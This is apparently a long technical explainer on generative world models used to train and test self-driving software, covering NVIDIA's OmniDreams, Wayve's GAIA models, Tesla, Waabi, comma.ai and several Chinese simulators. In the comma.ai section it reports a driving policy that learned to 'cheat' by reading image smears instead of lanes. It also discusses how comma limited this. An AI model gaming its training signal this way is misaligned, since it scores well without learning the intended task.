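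Comparing the generated clip with the recording, pixel by pixel, would be the wrong test, because the model may have produced a perfectly good street that happens to differ from the real one. NVIDIA uses distribution matching distillation instead. The computer adds noise to the generated clip and passes it to two other networks. The first is the teacher, a slow model that generates whole clips and has learned from real driving. The second trains continually on the student's latest output, so it represents what the student tends to produce. Each estimates what lies beneath the noise, and training moves the student's clip in the direction of

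f_teacher(x̂_t, t) − f_student(x̂_t, t)

where x̂_t is the generated clip with noise added and the two f's are the estimates. If the student makes every car too glossy, the second network expects gloss and the teacher does not, so the difference points towards duller paint. Where the two networks agree, nothing changes.

The student also learns to generate video in two denoising steps. It starts from pure noise and makes a rough estimate of the video, then the computer mixes some noise back in and the student estimates again. On 16 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors, the two steps take 121 milliseconds to produce 16 frames from each of four cameras, or about half a second of driving. At that rate, 50 steps would take about three seconds.

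To limit computation, NVIDIA applies each correction only to how the model generates the current frames, not to how it generated the earlier frames that led to the problem. The model therefore probably learns more about recovering from earlier errors than about avoiding them. When the teacher had learned from short clips, the model's long runs developed shifting, distorted scenery, so NVIDIA added a second round of training with a teacher that had learned from longer clips. This helped a good deal, though quality still declines over a 20-second run.

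To run faster, the four-camera version uses only the last 32 frames, just over a second of video, plus the first frame of the run. Genie 3 has a memory of about a minute. If a cyclist spends three seconds behind a bus, the frames that showed the cyclist just before are no longer directly available to the network. AlpaSim still has the cyclist's position and speed, so the cyclist should reappear at the right place and time, though quite possibly in a different jacket. Position and timing matter more than appearance for testing a car.

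### Did the quality survive?

NVIDIA scored the single-camera version after the main stages, on 1,000 clips that it had kept out of training:

| Version | FVD (lower is better) | Vehicle detection (higher is better) | Lane detection (higher is better) | Mismatch between frames (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow model that generates whole clips | 26.8 | 0.378 | 0.823 | 1.83 |
| After Diffusion Forcing | 31.7 | 0.221 | 0.775 | 1.87 |
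| After Self Forcing, two steps | 24.8 | 0.400 | 0.828 | 1.90 |

The researchers computed the detection scores by running existing vehicle and lane detectors on the generated video and checking whether the detections matched the drawings. A low score means cars are missing, misplaced or hard to recognise.

Switching to forward-only generation made the video much worse, especially the vehicles, but Self Forcing more than reversed the loss. Surprisingly, the two-step model beat the slow one. NVIDIA attributes this partly to the last stage's training data, 58,000 clips selected for being high-quality and demanding, so the gain isn't purely due to the method. The comparison also lacks the detectors' scores on real footage. If the generated cars are cleaner and more typical than real ones, a detector will find them more easily, and a higher score would then be a bad sign for a simulator. Consistency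 between successive frames got slightly worse at each stage, although *NVIDIA OmniDreams* lists it among the final model's strengths.

The best quality and the best speed also come from different set-ups. NVIDIA ran its speed tests with a lightweight decoder, which turns the compressed video into a picture as the last step in making a frame. With that decoder, FVD rises from 24.8 to 45.4, and vehicle detection falls to 0.376. The real-time version is therefore well behind the slow model on FVD and about level with it on vehicle detection.

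NVIDIA's next simulator lost more quality in the conversion to a fast model. In *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI*, human raters gave the slow model an average of 1.72 out of 3 for overall video quality and the fast four-step model 1.39. The lowest mark, 1, means severe degradation or something physically impossible, even briefly, and an average of 1.39 implies that at least 61% of the fast model's 319 clips received it. The test was hard because software had extracted the layouts imperfectly from other videos, and the raters preferred the fast model's lanes and traffic lights. The researchers also found it hard to judge how much Self Forcing to use in the last stage, since objects floated in the air with too little and the picture flickered with too much.

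### One turn of the loop

Suppose a car in the next lane is about to cut in ahead of the tested car. The Alpamayo policy receives the latest camera frames and plans a path for the next few seconds. AlpaSim commits the tested car and everyone else to their planned paths for the next 16 frames, calculates their positions at each frame, and sends these to OmniDreams. OmniDreams draws the maps for the four cameras, runs its two denoising steps and returns 64 pictures. AlpaSim passes them to the policy at the simulated moments when real cameras would have taken them. After the sixteenth frame, the policy's new plan takes effect and the cycle starts again.

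A cycle of sixteen frames at 30 frames a second lasts 533 milliseconds. If the other car begins to cross the line just after a cycle starts, it appears in the pictures immediately, but the tested car keeps to its old path until the cycle ends. At 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour), the tested car travels 16 metres in a full cycle. In its standard tests, Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan ten times a second, or every three metres at that speed. When NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with NuRec, it slowed all the policies to one plan every 533 milliseconds, and the two simulators ranked them in the same order. A policy that hits the car ahead at this slower rate might have stopped in time at its normal one.

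Shorter groups reduce the problem. The single-camera version generates eight frames at a time, which cuts the distance to eight metres, and NVIDIA's November simulator generates 12, for a distance of 12 metres. But generating more frames together may produce better video. Some policies can also update their plans without new pictures, which would let the car adjust its path during a cycle. NVIDIA considered this for AlpaSim but rejected it, mainly because it puts events out of order and can cause obscure bugs. The company aims to eventually generate one frame at a time.

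OmniDreams also does little to make the other drivers realistic. It fills in how a pedestrian's legs move, but in the standard version, boxes from a recording or from AlpaSim's traffic program determine where the pedestrian goes.

### What would it cost?

Sixteen GB300 processors generate four camera views, each at 105 frames a second, which is 3.5 times as fast as real time. One simulated hour takes 16 ÷ 3.5, or about 4.6 processor-hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 10 billion miles take 333 million hours, so simulating them would use about 1.5 billion processor-hours, or roughly 174,000 processors running continuously for a year.

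This calculation is an illustration based on NVIDIA's figures, not an estimate for Waymo, whose model, hardware and sensors are different. Waymo also hasn't said that it generates camera images for all its simulated miles. The calculation leaves out the driving policy, the traffic program and the updates to the video model's memory, which NVIDIA runs in parallel and doesn't count.

Running the simulator slower than real time would take about half as much processor time. A single GB300 generates the same 16 frames in 1.29 seconds, or 2.4 processor-hours per simulated hour. This is more efficient because splitting the work among 16 processors wastes some of their capacity. Overnight software tests don't need real-time speed, but it matters when a person is driving or when the simulator is connected to equipment that can't be slowed down.

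Simulating more sensors takes more computing power. NVIDIA's November simulator, with seven cameras and lidar, reaches 16.7 frames a second on 16 GB200 processors, at a lower resolution. It needs about 29 processor-hours per simulated hour, more than six times as many as OmniDreams. These measurements used drawings prepared in advance, so a run with a live driving policy would take somewhat longer.

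NVIDIA acknowledges that a generative simulator needs much more computing power than a reconstruction. It has also trained a version of OmniDreams that repairs the images rendered from a reconstruction. This version starts from a rendering with blurred patches and ghostly outlines, rather than from pure noise, and moves it towards a clean picture. The street keeps its real geometry, and the model has much less to generate.

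### From simulator to driver

A model that predicts how a street will look in half a second has to represent where the cars are and how they are moving. A driving policy needs the same information, so NVIDIA's researchers took a version of the single-camera OmniDreams that had not yet learned to follow the drawings and trained it to drive. They call the result a world-action model.

The network needed few changes. It receives a wide and a telephoto view of the road ahead and the car's movements over the previous 1.6 seconds. A small additional network then plans the next 6.4 seconds as a series of 64 points. During training, the model learned to remove noise from video and from the planned path at the same time. When it drives, it skips video generation. The large network runs once and only the small one needs several denoising steps, so driving takes far less computation than simulating.

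In AlpaSim, the new policy had a collision in 4.2% of runs, against 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5, a model about five times as large. The test used 574 scenes from NVIDIA's NuRec dataset that the new policy had not trained on, and NVIDIA describes the results as preliminary. If each scene ran once, those rates correspond to about 24 and 40 collisions. Most of the improvement is in collisions from behind, which fell from 5.3% to 3.0%, or from about 30 scenes to 17. Frontal collisions fell from 1.0% to 0.9%, a difference of less than one scene. If the cars behind were following recorded paths and could not brake, a policy could avoid many rear collisions without driving more safely, by keeping closer to the speed of the original drive.

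Alpamayo 1.5 may be a fairly easy baseline to beat, too. KE:SAI reports that its policy, which has only 68 million parameters and was trained in less than a day on eight processors, also scores higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. A small model can evidently do well in these tests without first learning to generate video. NVIDIA's published comparison is only with Alpamayo 1.5, which differs in size, design and training data, so it doesn't show how much the video training contributed. To measure that, NVIDIA would have to compare its model with the same 2-billion-parameter network trained to drive from scratch.

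The idea has nevertheless spread to robots. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA announced GR00T 2, a world-action model built on Cosmos. For cars, a policy both made from and tested in OmniDreams could share the simulator's blind spots, because the two learned from much the same video. Waymo's Driver and Critic could have a similar problem.

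## Which world models do Wayve, Tesla, Waabi and comma.ai use?

Wayve, Tesla, Waabi and comma.ai have each built a driving simulator for their own driving software, whereas NVIDIA publishes its simulator for other companies to adapt. Wayve and Waabi write mostly about using theirs for testing. comma.ai trains a driving policy inside its simulator and has put that policy in customers' cars. Tesla has demonstrated a simulator but published very little about how it works or how accurate it is.

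### Wayve

Wayve, a British company, develops driving software for carmakers to install in their vehicles. It published its first generative world model, GAIA-1, on 3 October 2023. The model had 9 billion parameters, according to The Engineer's *Wayve announces first generative AI model for autonomous driving*.

Like Genie 1, GAIA-1 predicted codes instead of pixels, but only GAIA-1 received actions as an input. It turned video, text and the car's actions into one sequence and learned to predict what came next, as a language model does with words. A diffusion model then decoded the predictions into video, as *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

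*GAIA-2* (2025) describes the successor, which uses diffusion to generate matching views from several cameras at once. Engineers can control it with structured inputs, such as the car's movement, the positions of other road users and the weather. These inputs are similar to the scene layouts that Waymo and NVIDIA use.

GAIA-2 can also generate video to match an embedding, a list of numbers into which Wayve's driving model compresses a street scene. If the driving software handles a junction badly, an engineer could use that junction's embedding to generate similar ones without describing what made it difficult. But an embedding contains only what the driving model detected. If the software failed because it missed a cyclist, the cyclist may also be missing from the embedding and the new scenes.

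Wayve launched GAIA-3 on 2 December 2025. It has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and a video tokenizer twice as large, according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*. A larger tokenizer can preserve more detail, and EVMagz gives road signs as an example.

GAIA-3's main change is its purpose. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) describes the model as purpose-built for evaluating driving software. An engineer can start from a real drive, rather than an invented street, and change the path of Wayve's car. GAIA-3 then generates what the cameras would have recorded from the new path and keeps the rest of the scene unchanged.

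Suppose a Wayve car was following another car at 15 metres a second, 25 metres behind, when the car in front braked to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. If the software takes half a second to react, it has to brake at about 2.5 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, which is fairly gentle. An engineer can now turn the recording into an emergency, without endangering anyone, by moving the Wayve car forward so that it is only five metres behind when the other car brakes. The Wayve car then has to brake at about 4.4 metres per second squared.

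Replaying a driver's recorded movements works well when that driver is in front, because they probably weren't paying much attention to the car behind. It works less well when two cars are merging, because the replayed driver can't respond to the other car's changed path.

Press accounts of GAIA-3 also leave unclear how much control the driving software has during such a test. If an engineer fixes the new path in advance, the test shows how the software responds to images from a dangerous position, but not whether its response would have got the car out of danger. Testing that requires a closed loop.

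The online overview *World Models & End-to-End Approaches in Autonomous Driving* lists several other uses, including large numbers of tests in the style of NCAP, the programmes that rate the safety of new cars. It also mentions checking generated scenes against lidar. Even if GAIA-3 produces only video, the original drive may include lidar measurements, which engineers can use to check whether a generated wall is in the same place as the real one. This test is stricter than judging whether the video looks right, but it works only for objects that were present during the recording.

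Wayve has published little about how well its simulated tests predict driving on the road. EVMagz reports that in early internal tests, simulated performance with GAIA-3 "aligns more closely" with real results, but it gives no figure for the agreement. The online overview also reports a fivefold fall in the share of synthetic tests that Wayve rejects. The practical benefit depends on the starting share. A fall from 50% to 10% would give engineers 90 usable tests from every 100 instead of 50, while a fall from 5% to 1% would give them 99 instead of 95. The figure also measures only how many tests pass Wayve's quality checks, and a test that passes can still give the wrong result for the driving software.

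DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the British government, may provide a better answer. According to EVMagz, Wayve and the Warwick Manufacturing Group at the University of Warwick are investigating whether models such as GAIA-3 are good enough for formal safety evaluation. So that question was still open in late 2025, even though Wayve had launched GAIA-3 as a validation tool.

Wayve does not appear to have announced a successor to GAIA-3, but its driving software is getting closer to mass production. Lambert (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* that Mercedes-Benz signed an agreement in September 2026 to put the software in future cars within two years. Supplying several carmakers gives Wayve an extra reason to want a good simulator, because each car model has its cameras in slightly different places and Wayve can't collect a whole fleet's recordings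 for each model.

### Tesla

In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI, gave a keynote at a workshop at ICCV, a computer-vision conference. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) describes the talk as the first structured technical account of the AI behind Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driving software.

Tesla's Elluswamy showed a neural simulator that generates the views from several of the car's cameras in response to driving actions. Every recorded drive contains both video and actions, so a company with a large fleet can use the same recordings to train a driving policy, which predicts the action from the video, and a simulator, which predicts the next video from the action. Tesla's cars drive with cameras alone, so the simulator doesn't have to generate lidar data that matches the video.

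According to a summary shared by the Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt, testers can add a pedestrian to the simulator or make another vehicle cut in. They can also replay a past failure to check whether new software handles it better, or drive in the generated world themselves in nearly real time. Tesla is applying the same video system to its humanoid robot, Optimus.

The replay of failures sounds like the most useful of these, since Waymo's experience suggests that real failures make better tests than invented scenes. If FSD once failed to stop for a cyclist and the new version stops in the generated replay, the new version may be better, or the generated cyclist may be easier to see than the real one was. Running the old software in the same replay would help to settle this. If it stops too, the replay has lost whatever caused the original failure, and the new version's success is very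 little evidence of improvement. Tesla may run this check routinely, but it has not published the results.

Scoring is another difficulty. Unless Tesla tracks positions in a separate program, as NVIDIA does with AlpaSim, a person or a program has to judge from the images whether the car hit the pedestrian. That is easy in a head-on collision but much harder when a mirror passes a few centimetres from an elbow.

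In the runs that Elluswamy chose to show publicly, Tesla's simulator generated several synchronised views that responded to steering and braking. Tesla does not appear to have published a technical paper describing the simulator's size, how it was trained, how precisely it follows commands or how often its results agree with real drives. Elluswamy spoke again in June 2026, at a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR in Denver. 天天值得买's *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (2026), a Chinese article about that talk, has "closed loop" and "simulator" among its keywords, so Tesla is evidently still working on simulation.

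In November 2026 Tesla put generated video to a different use in its customers' cars. Reality View, a feature of FSD version 15, fills the central screen with a realistic picture of the car and its surroundings. The view can swing round to the front of the car as it reverses out of a parking space. Elon Musk wrote that this is real-time AI video with no game engine, and that it needs only half of one neural-network accelerator on the car's AI4 chip, according to 新智元's *马斯克把GTA 6搬上特斯拉！FSD端到端实时生世界，一脚油开进3A游戏* (2026). Seyfferth's *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht* (2026) reports that the model has a billion parameters.

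That is impressive engineering, given that NVIDIA used 16 data-centre processors to run OmniDreams faster than real time. The comparison is loose, because OmniDreams generates four camera views for driving software, whereas Reality View only has to look good to a person. But Reality View shows the street as it is now, whereas a test simulator has to show what would happen if the car did something else. Tesla might have derived Reality View from its simulator, or the reverse, but neither account of Reality View establishes a connection.

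People easily take Reality View's generated pictures as evidence of what the driving software recognises. 新智元 mentions an owner who was amazed that FSD could recognise ocean waves. It may be able to, but a video model that has learned what coast roads look like might also draw waves because they usually appear there, whether or not the driving software uses that information.

### Waabi

Waabi, founded in 2021 by the computer scientist Raquel Urtasun, develops self-driving trucks. Tech Brew (2025) reported in April that its trucks were driving on public roads in Texas with safety drivers, and that Waabi planned to start driverless operations later that year.

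Waabi's simulator, Waabi World, is closer to a reconstruction-based simulator than to Genie 3. Waabi says it rebuilds the shape, appearance and materials of real objects and backgrounds from lidar and camera recordings. Engineers can reuse the rebuilt objects in scenes that never happened. The simulator generates sensor data in nearly real time and runs in a closed loop with the complete driving software.

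Waabi's most distinctive contribution is the 99.7% realism score it announced for Waabi World on 11 March 2025. Urtasun called on other companies to publish their own scores, and told Tech Brew that no amount of testing is worth anything if the simulation does not match reality.

Waabi argues that the most direct way to measure a simulator's realism is to compare how the truck drives in a simulated scenario and in an identical real one. Researchers have often compared overall statistics instead, such as how frequently the vehicle brakes hard in simulation and on the road. These statistics can match even when the simulator is wrong every time. If the real truck brakes hard only in the first of two situations, and the simulated truck only in the second, both brake hard half the time.

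Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* describes the paired test. During a real drive, Waabi records data from all the sensors and the internal state of the driving software. It then recreates a moment from the recording in Waabi World, runs the simulation from there, and measures how far the simulated truck diverges from what the real truck did on the same stretch of road.

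The internal state matters because it includes the driving software's memory. After following a car for five seconds, the software has a good estimate of that car's speed. If Waabi restarted the software with an empty memory, the simulated truck might brake differently for a reason unrelated to the simulator.

This is a much better measure than the ones most companies offer, because it tests the thing that matters, which is whether the driving comes out the same. It also partly answers an objection from Philip Koopman, a researcher in self-driving safety, who said of synthetic data in an interview with Axios, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" In a paired test, the ground truth is the real drive. (Waabi defended its figure in the same article, in February 2026.)

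The 99.7% figure describes how closely the paired drives match. It is not the share of tests in which the simulator gives the right answer, or the probability that a truck that is safe in Waabi World will be safe on the road. How much a mismatch matters also depends on its direction. A truck at 60 miles an hour covers about 800 metres in 30 seconds. If the remaining 0.3% were a share of that distance, it would be 2.4 metres. A simulated truck 2.4 metres too far along the road is less than a tenth of a second early, which hardly matters, but one 2.4 metres too far to the side is in the next lane.

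The score is also an average, according to Waabi's product page. An average of 99.7% could mean that every run was nearly perfect, or that 997 of 1,000 runs were perfect and three went completely wrong, and those three would matter most for safety. The score also depends on the mix of drives. On an empty motorway the truck stays in its lane at a steady speed, which even a crude simulator would reproduce quite well. A separate score for runs in which the truck had to brake or swerve would be more informative.

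A more basic limitation is that a paired test needs a real drive to compare with, and Waabi will usually not have one for a pile-up or a pedestrian on a motorway at night. Also, as long as the simulated truck stays close to the real truck's path, the other drivers have no reason to behave differently from the recording. The simulator can therefore score very well even if it models drivers' reactions poorly, and modelling those reactions well matters most in the tests for which no recording exists.

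Waabi partly addresses this with mixed-reality tests, which it described in July 2025. A real truck drives on a closed track among simulated vehicles. According to Waabi, the simulator alters the truck's lidar and camera data in real time before the driving software receives it, so the software responds as though those vehicles were there. The truck's brakes, tyres and weight are real, which removes the uncertainty about vehicle physics that affects a purely simulated flood or snowstorm. However, the virtual drivers are only as realistic as the simulator makes them, and the tests can't run faster than real time.

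### comma.ai's first simulator, and how the policy cheated

comma.ai sells a small device that owners fit in their own cars. It runs openpilot, open-source software that steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane while the driver stays alert and ready to take over. The company has published far more about how it trains its software than Wayve, Tesla or Waabi, and its world model has a different job. It is a place for the policy to learn, and engineers use it much less as a test.

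Driving policies are trained in a simulator because imitating human drivers is not enough. Suppose a policy learns only from recordings and steers a tenth of a degree too far to the left. At 30 metres a second, the car drifts about five centimetres every second and is half a metre off centre after ten seconds. People seldom drive there, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, a post on comma's blog, reports that policies trained purely by imitation do drift like this. To learn to recover, a policy has to train on the results of its own mistakes.

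comma's first simulator shifted the pictures from real drives. Software estimated the distance to everything in a frame and redrew the frame from a slightly different position. If the camera moves sideways by a distance Δ, an object at distance Z moves across the picture by roughly

f Δ / Z

where f is the focal length of the camera in pixels. With f = 400 (an invented figure) and a shift of half a metre, a parked car ten metres away moves 20 pixels and a wall 50 metres away moves four. This leaves a gap 16 pixels wide beside the parked car, where the new view shows a piece of wall that the real camera never recorded. The software has to fill the gap with a guess, and the guess is often a smear.

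The width of the smear is proportional to Δ, so it shows exactly how far the simulated car is from the recorded path. In training, the correct action is always to steer back to that path, so the policy can score very well by measuring smears and ignoring the lane, which comma calls cheating. Real roads have no smears, so a policy that relies on them won't detect that the car is off centre.

In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, the paper that the blog post accompanies, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) limited the cheating with a bottleneck. The part of the network that reads the images can pass only about 700 bits of information to the part that plans the path. A single colour picture of 128 by 256 pixels contains nearly 800,000 bits, so the network has to discard almost everything and favour the position of the lane and the car ahead over the texture of a smear.

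One standard way to impose such a limit is to add random noise to the numbers that pass through. Each number can then carry at most

½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

where S is the variance of the signal and N that of the noise. With 500 numbers, for example, a limit of 700 bits corresponds to a signal about six times as strong as the noise. The price is that the policy may also lose details it needs.

The shifted pictures also became unusable more than about four metres from the recorded position, which no bottleneck could fix. Four metres is enough to practise steering within a lane, but a simulated car driving 5 metres a second faster than the recorded one is four metres ahead after 0.8 seconds. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to choose a speed, and comma acknowledges that earlier versions did not drive at a reliable speed on motorways.

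### Learning inside the world model

The learned simulator generates every frame from scratch, so it can follow the car much further from the recorded path. According to *openpilot 0.11*, comma's description of the 2026 release, the simulator is a diffusion model with 2 billion parameters, the same size as OmniDreams. Comma trained it on 2.5 million minutes (nearly 42,000 hours) of driving video from customers' cars. That is about two and a half times as much as the larger of NVIDIA's two collections, but it lacks NVIDIA's detailed labels.

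The model generates a wide and a narrow view, each 128 by 256 pixels, five times per second of simulated driving. Each view has about one twenty-eighth as many pixels as a Genie 3 frame. The small size reduces computation, so one processor can produce 12.2 frames a second, more than twice as fast as real time, even with 15 denoising steps per frame.

The world model also has to provide the driving examples that the policy learns from. When the policy drifts half a metre to the left, there is no recording of what a human would do next, so an extra part of the model, the plan head, predicts the path the car should take.

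If the plan head were trained on human driving alone, its paths would be poor examples to learn from. People who drive half a metre left of centre usually have a reason, so the most likely continuation is that they stay there. comma solves this by also giving the world model frames from later in the recorded drive, which it calls future anchoring. The model then has to produce frames and a path that connect the present position with the future one. If the car will be in the middle of the lane a few seconds from now, the path has to steer back. In comma's demonstration, a model with an anchor recovers after a half-metre push to the left, and comma shows a model without one for contrast.

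The policy learns to imitate a teacher model that receives the future frames, but it never receives them itself because it won't have them on the road.

In the 2026 version, each training run has two seconds of real video before the simulated part and one second of real video after it, with up to seven seconds in between for the model to fill. A recent copy of the policy looks at the latest frames and chooses how to steer and accelerate. The simulator adds disturbances, such as a delay in the steering or a slope in the road, then generates the next frame for the movement that results, and the plan head recommends a path from there. The cycle repeats five times per simulated second. Training then adjusts the policy to reduce

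E[ ℓ(π(o), a(o)) ], averaged over frames o from the policy's own drives

where π(o) is what the policy does when it receives the frames o, a(o) is what the world model recommends, and ℓ is a penalty that grows with the difference between them. The formula for ordinary imitation looks almost the same, but there the frames come from drives by people. Here, as the policy changes, it gets into different kinds of trouble, and the training data change with it.

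The world model has to follow the policy's commands accurately, or the policy will learn the wrong relation between turning the wheel and moving across the lane. comma checks this by commanding a deviation and using another network to estimate from the images how far the camera moved. The first results were not good enough, but they improved a lot when comma applied guidance, in which the model makes one prediction with the command and one without, then exaggerates the difference. comma shows these results as graphs and doesn't give an average error.

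Future anchoring probably also limits the gradual build-up of errors that affects other autoregressive models, because each rollout lasts at most seven seconds and has to end at a real image.

But the same feature that makes this simulator useful for training makes it unsuitable for safety tests, which need a simulator in which the car can crash. The frames at the end come from a real drive that, in nearly every case, went well. If the policy brakes too late for a stopped lorry, the model is biased toward generating a sequence that still ends with an undamaged car further down the road. The effect can be strong. In examples from comma's blog post, a traffic light turns green because it is green in the anchor.

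### Can the policy still cheat?

comma argues that a policy won't cheat as long as it is smaller than the simulator, since the simulator is then too complex for it to exploit. This seems too optimistic. The trick with the smears was simple, and a small network learned it easily. What matters is whether the simulator's mistakes are *informative*, and a small network can use an informative mistake however large the simulator is.

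A better reason to expect less cheating is that the world model generates all the frames in the same way. The old simulator damaged only the shifted frames, and the damage grew with the shift. With the world model, a frame from the middle of the lane and one from half a metre to the left should have much the same flaws, so the policy should have fewer clues about the shift. Some clue may remain, and the best test is whether the car recovers on a real road.

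### On the road

comma moved its customers to the new method in stages. With *openpilot 0.10*, in 2025, the world model became the instructor, but the policy still practised on shifted pictures of real drives. Version 0.11 was the first in which the world model produced both the pictures and the advice. It came out on 17 March 2026, according to *comma.ai openpilot*, an independent technical summary.

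comma believes that this is the first robot of any kind, sold to real users, to have learned entirely in a learned simulation. "Entirely" seems to apply to the part of the software that chooses the actions. Another network, which finds lane lines, road edges and the car ahead, trains separately. comma uses its outputs mainly for the display, but also as a fallback for detecting a car in front.

The road evidence is encouraging but limited. Goff and colleagues tested their policies with 500 openpilot users, and the policies controlled only the steering. Policies trained in either simulator could drive without hand-written rules, and comma's blog post describes the performance as "great". In version 0.11, comma extended the method to speed control. In its simulated tests on an empty motorway, the new policy settles on a sensible speed more confidently than earlier ones, and comma also reports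 better reactions to parked cars.

The company's main figure from real use is how often drivers turn on Experimental mode, in which the learned policy also controls speed. Users of the test version now choose it more often than the older cruise control. This is meaningful because people turn off features that feel unsafe, but it measures comfort and trust much better than safety. A policy that brakes smoothly every day but fails once in a million miles would score very well. People who install test versions are also probably more forgiving than most.

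On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai's devices after five crashes in which cars using openpilot ran into stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Three people died and 11 were injured. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*.

The present evidence isn't enough to blame the world model for these deaths. One of the two fatal crashes happened in Louisiana in February 2026, before the release of version 0.11, and the car was running FrogPilot, another developer's modified version of openpilot, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). Regulators have confirmed that comma's system was on in several of the crashes, but the published accounts don't establish which version each car had or whether the learned policy was controlling its speed. comma warns that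 openpilot may respond poorly to stationary vehicles, and it deliberately limits how hard the software can brake, so even a perfect policy would hit some of these vehicles.

Still, comma's simulator seems badly suited to teaching a policy to handle a stopped vehicle on a fast road. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 150 metres and ten seconds to stop, which is longer than a seven-second rollout. If the narrow camera view covers 30 degrees (an assumed figure), a car 150 metres away is about six pixels wide in the generated picture, and the policy has to learn from those pixels that the car isn't moving. Version 0.11 may well be better at this than its predecessors, as comma's remark about parked cars suggests. But a larger picture and a longer rollout would probably help more than making the street look more realistic.

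## What have Chinese carmakers and suppliers built?

Chinese teams published several driving simulators in 2026 and disclosed far more about how they work than Waymo, Wayve or Tesla have. *HorizonDrive* (2026) came out in May, and *ZYT-World* (2026) and *HelloWorld* in September. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) followed in November and describes the latest simulator from Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars. HorizonDrive generates the view from one camera, while the other three can generate seven views at once.

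It is not always clear who made these models. HorizonDrive is a joint project of five universities and Horizon Robotics, a Chinese maker of driving chips. The "ZYT AI Team" behind ZYT-World apparently belongs to Zhuoyu Technology, a supplier of driver-assistance systems that began as part of the drone maker DJI. The "HelloWorld Team" doesn't name its employer, but the employer is probably a carmaker or a large supplier, because the team had 1.9 million 40-second clips from a fleet of seven-camera cars.

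All four teams started from general video models. HelloWorld began as Cosmos-Predict 2.5, as did NVIDIA's OmniDreams, and the other three teams adapted versions of Wan, an open video generator from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### ZYT's four requirements

ZYT sets four requirements for a simulator that feeds a driving policy. The simulated cameras must match the real car's in number, lens, position and resolution. The scene must respond to the car's movement at every step, and engineers must be able to edit the roads, traffic and signals. The views must agree with each other and stay consistent over time, even when the car returns to a place by a different path. The whole process must run fast enough to keep up with the policy on a fixed amount of hardware.

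ZYT compares its model with eight others. Of these, X-World, apparently from the carmaker XPeng, has the most similar camera setup. It generates seven views, one of them from a fisheye lens, and produces groups of frames in four denoising steps. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* lists X-World as a real-time simulator with runs of about 24 seconds.

The comparison also lists ZYT-World as responding frame by frame, and X-World and OmniDreams as responding only once per group of frames. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because each ZYT "frame" is a compressed one that stands for four video frames. At ten video frames a second, the car can change course every 0.4 seconds, compared with every 0.53 seconds in the four-camera version of OmniDreams and every 0.27 seconds in the single-camera version.

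ZYT took the first requirement unusually seriously. Its cars have three ordinary cameras and four fisheye cameras, each of which covers more than 180 degrees. In an ordinary camera, an object at an angle θ from the centre line appears this many pixels from the centre of the picture:

x = f tan θ

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 400 (an invented figure), an object at 45 degrees appears 400 pixels from the centre and one at 80 degrees about 2,270 pixels away. At 90 degrees the distance is infinite, so no picture of this kind can cover 180 degrees. ZYT's fisheye cameras follow a different rule in the horizontal direction:

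x = f θ

with θ in radians. An object at 45 degrees now appears 314 pixels from the centre, and one at 100 degrees, slightly behind the camera, appears at 698. The same cyclist therefore has a different shape in each kind of picture. If the simulator supplied ordinary pictures to software that expects fisheye ones, the software might miss the cyclist for a reason that has nothing to do with driving.

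To give the network this geometry, ZYT supplies six numbers for every pixel, which form two vectors:

d and o × d

Here d is the direction of the pixel's line of sight and o is the camera's position relative to the previous frame. Together they define a line in space for any lens. Each camera also keeps its own resolution and aspect ratio, from almost square to five times as wide as it is high.

Matching cameras don't make up for a lack of training data on some kinds of driving, though. Even after ZYT rebalanced its training clips, 93.7% of them showed dry weather and less than 1% showed speeds above 86 kilometres an hour (53 mph). ZYT-World may therefore be much less reliable on a motorway than in a city.

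### One model for data and simulation

HelloWorld has 2 billion parameters and generates its seven views from the car's path, a map and 3D boxes for the other road users. The same network makes training data and runs interactive simulations, which differ mainly in where the path comes from. To make data, an engineer fixes the path in advance and changes something in a recorded scene. In one example, a pedestrian steps out from in front of a parked bus. In an interactive simulation, a driving policy supplies the path a little at a time. HelloWorld's developers used NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 as the policy.

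The network has separate inputs for the car's path and for the map and boxes. This let the developers begin training on video without maps or boxes, because software can estimate how the camera moved in almost any video. About 65% of the clips in the first stage came from outside the fleet, including city walks, house tours and video games. Later stages used only footage from the fleet's synchronised cameras, and training ended with only the recordings that had maps and boxes.

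Because 83% of the fleet's 1.9 million clips were tagged "straight road", the developers kept only about 498,000, including every usable clip with a rare tag. This raised the share with sharp turns from 4.9% to 18.4%. A 40-second clip of a sharp turn typically contains 25 seconds of approach and only eight of turning, so the developers also selected which few seconds of each clip to train on.

*HelloWorld* reports how far the generated camera ends up from where it should be, a measurement that neither DeepMind nor Waymo has published. A separate network estimated the camera's path from the finished video. Over ten seconds, the typical error was 1.9 metres for the fast version and 4.9 metres for its slower teacher model. An error of 1.9 metres is enough to put a car on the wrong side of a stop line, though some of the measured error may come from the estimating network itself.

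HelloWorld's developers acknowledge that it is not a validated closed-loop simulator. It doesn't model how other road users react or how the car's weight and tyres affect its movement. The developers show examples of the runs with Alpamayo but give no success rate.

### Learning from damaged video

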